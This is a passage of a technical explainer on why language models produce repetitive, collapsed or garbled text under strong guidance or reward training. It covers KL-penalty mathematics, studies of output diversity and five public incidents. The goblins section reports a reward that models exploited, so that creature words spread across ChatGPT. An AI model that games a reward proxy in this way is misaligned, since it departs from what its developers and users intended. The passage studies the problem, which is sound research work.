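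Best-of-N can still return bad text if the samples include it. At the 0.22% loop rate of GPT-2's unrestricted samples, a set of 512 would contain at least one loop about 68% of the time, and best-of-N would select a loop if the reward model overrated loops enough. Best-of-N also can't produce a good reply that the base model almost never writes, which is one reason people use stronger methods despite the risk.

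Reinforcement learning lacks this protection because it changes the probabilities themselves, and many small updates can make a rare text common. But it doesn't have to produce nonsense. When Khanov and colleagues compared it with ARGS on a smaller model, the average rewards were similar (5.88 for reinforcement learning and 5.98 for ARGS). The trained model's replies were more repetitive, with a diversity of 0.247 compared with 0.322 for ARGS.

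### Whether too much guidance is just a bad reward

Some failures under strong guidance, though perhaps not all, can be explained as reward over-optimisation, in which the decoder pushes a score that stands in for what people want too far and the replies get worse. The relatedness feature used by See and colleagues fits this description, because raising its weight made replies more similar to the message but less engaging.

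If a reward model matched people's judgments of complete replies perfectly, and the decoder sampled exactly from the tilted distribution, average quality could never fall as the weight rose. Over-optimisation of a learned reward therefore depends on errors in the reward model. But if ARGS used the same perfect reward model, its replies could still get worse as the weight rose, because ARGS would be using it to score unfinished sentences. Better training data wouldn't prevent this second problem, which is over-steering.

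Word features fail the test more clearly because they contain no mistakes. A feature for rare words measures exactly how rare each word is, so more data would not change its scores. When the chatbot answered a law student with a string of names and foreign words, it produced what the feature rewards, even though a reply made only of rare words is useless.

Like a flawed reward model, the rare-word feature can be described as a bad proxy, since it stands in for "interesting", but the two need different fixes. Developers can improve a reward model by collecting more comparisons, or limit the damage by penalising replies unlike its training data. For a word feature, they need to reduce its weight, limit how often it can add to the score, or leave the base model enough influence to form a sentence.

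Loops and empty outputs are even harder to fit into the explanation, since both occur without an auxiliary score. Calling the base model's own probability a "reward" would cover them, but it wouldn't explain why a phrase becomes more probable each time it appears, or why an empty translation can be more probable than any good one.

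## Mode collapse in trained models

In mode collapse, a trained model gives nearly the same output every time, even though many different outputs would be acceptable. Suppose a hundred people ask a chatbot about its weekend and all of them get "I went to the beach and swam until my hands were numb." Nothing repeats within the reply, so nobody would notice a problem without comparing replies. A model can also repeat itself within each reply but vary between replies, giving one person "sea sea sea sea" and the next "train train train train".

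Trained models can also produce outputs that differ in wording but are similar in meaning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 stories per prompt from versions of Olmo 3, an open family of models with a published checkpoint for each stage of training. Between the base model and the final reasoning model, a score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while a score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

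Mode collapse differs from searching for the mode because training can change the model's probabilities. A search returns the same text every time but leaves the model unchanged, so sampling can still produce other texts, as it does in translation models whose most likely output is empty. If a trained model gives the beach reply a probability of 0.999 and one alternative 0.001, sampling will almost never produce the alternative. Doubling the temperature, applied to whole replies, would still leave the beach reply at 97%.

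### How similar the answers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions taken from real chatbot use, and sampled 50 answers per question from each model. They measured similarity in meaning on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, the answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

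For comparison, answers to unrelated questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that this baseline is too low, because any two answers to the same question share a topic and usually a style. They found that pairs of answers expressing different ideas in reply to the same prompt, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. In the original data, pairs of answers to the same prompt passed 0.8 two to three times as often. Some excess similarity therefore remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated questions suggests.

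The two teams also disagree about the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues saw two visual clusters, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, 90.2% used a river, only 3.3% used weaving, and the rest were spread over many rarer metaphors. The answers therefore look more concentrated than two clusters would suggest, but time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

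Neither study shows that models are less varied than people, who have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human answers in a small pilot but didn't use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

### Two equally likely answers

Reward training usually includes a KL penalty, whose strength β is called the KL coefficient. The best possible result is the tilted distribution with a guidance weight of 1/β. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare two answers, A and B, under this distribution. The constant Z cancels, which leaves

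log [ p(A) / p(B) ] = log [ p₀(A) / p₀(B) ] + [ r(A) − r(B) ] / β

Suppose the base model finds A and B equally likely, and A's reward is 0.1 higher.

| KL coefficient | Equivalent guidance weight | Odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 22,000 to 1 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | more than 10⁴³ to 1 |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a common value. At that setting, if a reward model scored one of two equally good jokes 0.1 higher, a perfectly trained model would effectively never tell the other.

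Reward models probably do make such distinctions. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that reward models matched human ratings less well when the answers were of similar quality. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because any score has less to predict when answers are nearly equal. But even small errors in a reward model can cause collapse when the KL penalty is weak.

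If the two rewards are equal, the last term disappears and the odds stay as they were in the base model, whatever the value of β. Equal rewards are common in mathematics training, where every correct answer earns 1. If the base model uses one correct method nine times as often as another correct method, it will still do so after perfect training, and weakening the penalty won't change that ratio.

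### Whether the KL penalty prevents collapse

Korbak and Perez present the KL penalty as the solution to the collapse that pure reward maximisation causes. They stress that training needs the penalty even with a perfect reward, since people don't want a model that can write only one text, however good. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty rules out collapse, because every answer the base model could give keeps a probability above zero.

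This doesn't contradict GX-Chen and colleagues, who use the same formula. They count a model as collapsed when some high-reward answers have very little probability, even if it isn't zero. In the example with odds of 22,000 to 1, B is still possible, but a user would see it only about once in 22,000 answers.

Another possible cause is the direction of the KL divergence. Reverse KL, the usual kind, barely penalizes a model for ignoring some of the good answers, whereas forward KL penalizes it heavily. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) therefore names reverse KL as the cause. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this holds only when a model is too simple to match its target, like a single bell curve fitted to two separate peaks. A flexible enough model can match the target with either kind of KL, so whether it covers all the good answers depends on whether the target does. This is correct if training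 is perfect, but a real model that stops training early may not get close enough to its target for the argument to apply.

### What happened in training

GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. They repeated this with several KL coefficients and random seeds. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer, and most of those settled on 1, which the base model already preferred.

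The formula doesn't explain this result. With equal rewards and any positive KL coefficient, the best model keeps the base model's odds between 1 and 2, so no run should have settled on 2. The training process must have added to the collapse. The answer sampled more often probably gets reinforced more often, which turns a small lead into a large one. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximising average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. Its remedy divides each reward by the answer's current probability, so that rare answers get larger rewards.

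GX-Chen and colleagues instead raise the reward of good answers that the base model rarely gives. If the base model answers 1 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1, and β is 0.1, the reward for 2 rises by 0.1 × log 9 ≈ 0.22. This makes the two answers equally likely in the tilted distribution. In many runs, the model learned to give both about equally often.

Ordinary training caused much less collapse in their chat experiment. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with a reward model and counted distinct answers to creative questions. The base model averaged 4.01. Two ordinary training methods gave 3.96 and 3.88, differences well within the uncertainty of about 0.25, and the adjusted reward gave 4.14 or 4.62, depending on the kind of KL penalty. A concentrated target therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will collapse after limited training. *Conditioning Predictive Models* similarly points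 out that Korbak and Perez's result describes where training converges and is only suggestive of what happens in practice.

### Which stage of training removes the variety

Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), an early and influential report, described OpenAI's text-davinci-002 as far more confident and less varied than the base model, davinci. The report's original title attributed this to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but OpenAI hadn't trained the model that way. According to a later correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, OpenAI had used a related method with the same human feedback data.

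*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reports that text-davinci-002 was fine-tuned on highly rated samples, not trained with RLHF. In its early experiments, text-davinci-002 collapsed more than a model trained with RLHF, and some RLHF models gave more varied output than their base models. The original observations about text-davinci-002 still hold, but they are now evidence that a model can collapse without RLHF.

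Karouzos and colleagues tracked the loss of variety stage by stage in three lines of Olmo 3 models with seven billion parameters. The Think line learned from about 2.3 million worked answers by two other models. The Instruct line started from the Think line's fine-tuned checkpoint and learned from a wider range of sources. Both then went through preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, followed by reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero models had only reinforcement learning. The table gives changes in variety of meaning as percentages of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

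| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest loss of variety in both of the longer lines, although it uses no reward. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) shows that it minimises forward KL from the example answers to the model, so it penalises the model for leaving out anything in the examples. A model can therefore become narrow by copying narrow examples. This fits the results for the Think line, which had only two teachers. The Instruct line regained some variety when it trained on broader data, but it started from an already narrow model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

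The RL-Zero models kept nearly all their variety, which is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the formula. They had no KL penalty, so perfect training would have left only top-scoring answers. But many different answers can tie for the top score, and training presumably stopped long before it was perfect. The models were also much less accurate, solving 50% to 61% of the school maths problems in GSM8K compared with 93% for Think. Reinforcement learning can still reduce variety in some settings, as in the final stage of the Instruct line, which removed 37% of the base model's variety on GSM8K.

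Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, so losing it does no harm. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the drop in variety remained on the programming test HumanEval, but 83% remained on an instruction-following test. Similarity among the remaining answers is still a practical problem, because drawing many samples helps only if they differ. Taking the most common of 16 answers improved the base model's GSM8K accuracy by 24 points and Think's by 0.4, though Think had much less room to improve.

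### Raters and prompts

People who rate answers may also favour familiar text, a tendency called "typicality bias". If they prefer the more typical of two equally good answers, the reward model learns that preference and training amplifies it. This explanation is the basis for Verbalized Sampling, a 2025 prompting method that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) summarises.

We can estimate the size of the effect from the tilted distribution. Suppose the bias adds α · log p₀(y) to the reward, and the answers are otherwise equally good. Perfect training then raises each base probability to the power 1 + α/β, as a lower temperature would. If the base model tells one joke twice as often as another and α is 0.1, the odds become 4 to 1 when β is 0.1 and about 2,000 to 1 when β is 0.01. A slight preference for familiar answers could therefore have a large effect, but the calculation doesn't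 show that raters have this preference.

Verbalized Sampling is meant to recover the lost variety by asking the model for several answers at once, such as five jokes with a probability for each, and then sampling from the list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) finds that this does no better than asking for many answers without probabilities. On simple questions with up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o reached 92.8% coverage with the plain request and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. For Llama 8B, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. The benefit may come mostly from asking for a list. These results don't count against typicality bias as an explanation for mode collapse, which could be correct even if Verbalized Sampling is unnecessary.

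The format of the prompt may also contribute to collapse. Chat models receive each message inside a fixed template, and Karouzos and colleagues cite Yun and colleagues, who attribute collapse to these templates. Karouzos and colleagues tested a different part of the format by making the Think models skip the written reasoning before the answer. This lowered accuracy on hard tasks but restored almost no variety. They conclude that changes made when the model is used can't solve the problem alone, but a test of one format is too narrow to support that conclusion.

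Schaeffer and colleagues got some variety back by rewording the request. When they asked for metaphors in the voice of a poet known for startling images, or told the model to avoid the most obvious choice, the most common idea fell from 48% of the classifiable answers to about 34%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which wasn't statistically significant, and more answers couldn't be classified. This suggests that a collapsed model can still produce at least some alternatives, but it's unclear how many.

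### How far the likeness to strong guidance goes

Reward training with a KL penalty is mathematically similar to guided decoding. A KL coefficient of 0.01 defines the same tilted distribution as a guidance weight of 100, so both exaggerate a small difference in reward by the same amount. Fine-tuning on highly rated samples is also related to guidance. If the samples come from the base model and training reproduces their distribution exactly, the result is the base model conditioned on a high rating, which is equivalent to guidance with an infinite weight on a yes-or-no score. Even with an infinite weight, the output narrows only enough to exclude samples that the raters would not rate highly.

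Ordinary supervised fine-tuning only resembles strong guidance, because it has no reward whose weight could be increased. A model that copies two teachers perfectly will have their habits and limited range, and no guidance weight describes how it acquired them. The runaway preference for 1 or 2 similarly resembles a repetition loop, in which each repeat makes the next more likely. But the feedback in training acts from one update to the next and changes the model permanently, while in a loop it acts from one phrase to the next and stops when the text ends.

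Trained models also tend to fail differently from weighted decoding, which often ends in lists and loops. Reward training usually scores finished replies, so a model can collapse onto a single fluent one. Quality falls when training over-optimises a reward model, but a model can also lose variety without losing quality. A language model acting as judge preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, even though they varied 63% less in meaning.

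## Reports from deployed systems

Researchers running a weight sweep know what broke the text because they chose the guidance weight. People who use a commercial chatbot see only its replies and depend on the operator to explain strange ones. Five public cases show how much an outsider can learn from the replies alone.

| Case | What users saw | Cause given by the operator | Strong guidance? |
|---|---|---|---|
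| Golden Gate Claude, May 2024 | A bridge in most replies | An internal feature turned up on purpose | Yes |
| JSON mode, from November 2023 | Endless whitespace | A format rule with no matching instruction | Yes, a hard constraint |
| ChatGPT's goblins, from November 2025 | Readable replies with odd metaphors | A reward used in training | Only in training |
| ChatGPT, February 2024 | Invented words and loops | A fault in the calculations | None reported |
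| Grok Lite, August 2026 | Strings of unrelated words | No technical cause published | Unknown |

### The Golden Gate Bridge

For 24 hours in May 2024, the AI company Anthropic let the public try a version of its model Claude 3 Sonnet that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model suggested spending $10 on the bridge toll and wrote a love story about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge. When Willison (2024) asked it for pet pelican names, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate", to suit the bird's orange colour.

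Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, had found the feature behind this with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that approximates the model's internal state x as a sum of directions:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ · dᵢ

Each direction dᵢ is a feature, fᵢ is how active it is, and b is a constant. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, but on average fewer than 300 were active at each token. One feature was most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and less active on similar bridges and tourist attractions. Turning this feature up means replacing its fᵢ with a larger number, which is a form of activation steering.

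Strong amplification also changed how the model described itself. *Ladies and gentlemen, Golden Gate Claude* quotes an exchange from Anthropic in which the model, asked about its physical form, replied that it was the bridge. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* notes that Anthropic's intervention pinned the feature at ten times its activation. The reply is false but grammatical. Anthropic warned that the public version might behave in "jarring" ways, but its announcement mentions no loops or gibberish and gives no figure for the strength. The demonstration shows that strong amplification can leave grammar intact, but not how much stronger it would have to be to make the text repetitive or nonsensical.

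In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an outside attempt to repeat the demonstration on an open model, only a narrow range of steering strengths worked, and it was hard to find one that suited every prompt. The best strength was around half the typical size of the layer's activations. Adding a vector of that size at right angles to the internal state turns the state by about 27 degrees and makes it about 12% longer.

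Clamping the feature, which sets its activity to a fixed value, worked better than adding to it. Suppose the feature has an activity of 8 in a sentence about the tower and 0 in one about soup. Adding 10 raises these to 18 and 10, so an amount that works for the soup sentence may be too much for the tower sentence. Clamping at 10 gives 10 in both.

A hidden instruction to keep mentioning the bridge, or extra training on text about it, could have produced similar replies. Anthropic said it had used neither, but users couldn't have confirmed this from the conversation.

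### Whitespace in JSON mode

OpenAI's JSON mode makes a model write valid JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data, apart from some edge cases. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* warns developers that they must also ask for JSON in the conversation. Otherwise the model may produce "an unending stream of whitespace" until it reaches the token limit.

Developers encountered this problem in November 2023. *Bug*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, describes an endless response. Someone who appears to represent OpenAI replied that this was a known limitation and advised mentioning JSON in the system message (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation).

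Masking would explain the failure. Suppose a model is asked who won the 2020 World Series and is about to answer in prose. It gives "The" a probability of 0.95, a line break 0.002 and an opening brace 0.0001. JSON allows line breaks before the brace, so the mask removes "The" and keeps the other two. After rescaling, the line break has a probability of about 0.95.

If these numbers never changed, the model would write about 20 line breaks and then write the opening brace. But each line break may make the next more likely, as in other repetition loops. The mask also prevents the model from stopping before the JSON is complete, so the line breaks can continue until the output reaches its length limit.

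A stricter rule wouldn't help, because whitespace is legal and the weight on the rule is already infinite. Asking for JSON in the prompt helps because it changes the base model's probabilities. If the request raises the probability of the opening brace to 0.9, the model will almost certainly start the JSON at once.

OpenAI's interface now returns an error if the conversation doesn't contain the word "JSON", and Microsoft's *JSON mode* shows the same error in the company's own service. This catches developers who forget to ask for JSON, but the word can appear without being an instruction, as in the request posted in the November 2023 thread, where "json" appears in a tool's output.

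Of the five failures, this is the easiest to diagnose from outside, because developers know when JSON mode is on and can resend the same request with it off. They can also check in the response whether the model stopped because it ran out of tokens. In *Json format causes infinite "\n \n \n \n" in response*, one developer got many line breaks and tabs through the API but normal replies on OpenAI's test page. Comparing the two requests line by line would be a sensible next step, since the difference may lie in the instructions or settings.

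### Goblins

From November 2025, ChatGPT mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in its metaphors. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports complaints in 2026 that "goblin" was turning up in "almost every conversation". The replies were readable, and there was no drop in test scores to alert the developers.

In OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company traces the habit to training for "Nerdy", one of the personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT. The investigation went roughly like this:

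1. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming.
2. After a bigger rise with GPT-5.4, staff found that Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions.
3. They compared training outputs that contained either word with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward for being nerdy favoured the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets.
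4. They tracked the words during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both.

By the figures in the second step, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses. The Nerdy instructions asked for playful language, which explains part of the difference but not why goblins also spread to conversations without those instructions. OpenAI says training carried the habit over, partly because later models learned from text that earlier ones had written. It found many goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

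There is strong evidence that the reward favoured creature words, but weaker evidence that the habit spread from Nerdy training, because something else in the same training run could have raised mentions in both conditions. Training a second model without the reward would test this, but OpenAI reports no such experiment.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. It never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction not to mention them to Codex, its coding tool.

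This case partly resembles reward over-optimisation, since creature words earned reward that OpenAI had meant for playfulness. But the push on any one word was fairly mild. A rise of 175% makes a word 2.75 times as frequent, which for a rare word is roughly the effect of a bonus of 1.0 in weighted decoding. The setting that made See and colleagues' chatbot write strings of names and foreign words gave the rarest words a bonus of 10. The goblins can therefore be explained without strong guidance during decoding, and OpenAI's account doesn't mention any.

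### ChatGPT's nonsense in February 2024

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began giving some users nonsense. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT Has Been Losing Its Mind* quotes a reply that used made-up words such as "clicklies" and "grape-turn-tooth", then repeated "Happy listening!" without stopping. Both the nonsense and the loop look like products of extreme guidance.

OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) describes a failure apparently unrelated to strong guidance. It attributes the failure to an update meant to improve the service. Inference kernels, the programs that carry out the model's calculations on graphics processors, gave wrong results on certain hardware configurations. The model then "chose slightly wrong numbers", meaning the numbers that stand for tokens. ChatGPT was back to normal about seven and a half hours after OpenAI first announced that it was investigating.

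The explanation is somewhat ambiguous. In *Can someone explain to me what went wrong with ChatGPT*, a reader asks whether the model picked the wrong tokens, or picked the right ones and the software turned them into the wrong words. Wrong results from the kernels fit the first reading better. If the model did pick the wrong tokens, errors could build up from one token to the next, as they can under strong guidance, which may be why the output looks so similar in both cases.

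### Grok Lite in August 2026

Users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, had a similar experience in August 2026. TechCrunch spoke to people who had noticed the problem in Grok Lite on the morning of 19 August. Gizmodo's *Grok Is Having a Hard Time* cites TechCrunch's report that someone who asked for a PDF got a reply beginning "match it without and your they and two for planets".

*Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the TechCrunch report, adds that the fault seemed limited to direct requests on Grok's website. Grok's account on X was unaffected. Reloading the page often helped, but some users still got gibberish after several attempts. TechCrunch couldn't reproduce the problem.

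The only explanation came from the Grok account on X, which called the text a "rare temporary generation glitch". That phrase describes the symptom but not the cause. The OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026), an incident report with an AI-generated summary, presents the account's statement as an acknowledgement by xAI. But the chatbot writes the replies posted by Grok's account, and Gizmodo points out that a chatbot is a poor source on its own malfunctions. xAI did not answer TechCrunch's request for comment. According to TecnoAndroid's *Grok impazzisce sul web*, complaints had stopped by Friday and xAI had released no technical details.

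The text of the replies reveals little about the cause. TecnoAndroid describes replies that began sensibly and then became nonsense, as could happen if errors were building up, but the PDF reply was nonsense from its first words. Most of the words in that reply are common and they share no topic, so a bonus for rare or topical words doesn't seem to have caused it. Other kinds of guidance or a hardware fault like ChatGPT's could still have been involved.

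### Records that would identify the cause

Unreadable output alone does not identify its cause. An investigator with access to the system would want four things:

- **Guidance weights:** every weight in force at the time, including bans, format rules and changes to internal states.
- **Sampling settings:** the temperature and any limit on which tokens the decoder could draw.
- **Token probabilities:** the probability of each chosen token before and after guidance.
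- **A rerun without guidance:** the same model and the same preceding text, with every guidance weight at zero.

Suppose the word "cheese" appears in the middle of a sentence about planets. The probabilities below are invented, and the third column comes from an unguided rerun on a machine known to work.

| Before guidance | After guidance | Unguided rerun | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.6 | 0.00001 | Guidance |
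| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.00001 | Faulty calculation |
| 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | Faulty drawing of tokens, if it happens often |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | The model itself, or the text before the word |

A high temperature would instead slightly raise the probabilities of thousands of unlikely words at once. Activation steering could look like the faulty calculation in the second row, because it changes the internal states before the model produces any probabilities, but checking the record of the weights would distinguish the two.

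The rerun should start just before the first odd word. If it starts later, the model will continue text that is already broken and may write more nonsense even if the original fault is gone.

Outsiders can resend a prompt, but they can't choose the machine that answers it or see its settings. Rare faults are also easy to miss. If one reply in a hundred is gibberish, twenty attempts will all look normal 82% of the time. TechCrunch's failure to reproduce the Grok problem is therefore weak evidence about its cause.

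These records would not have shown why the model overused "goblin". It had learned the habit in training, so it would still have given the word too high a probability with every guidance weight at zero. OpenAI needed its training records to find out which reward had favoured the word.
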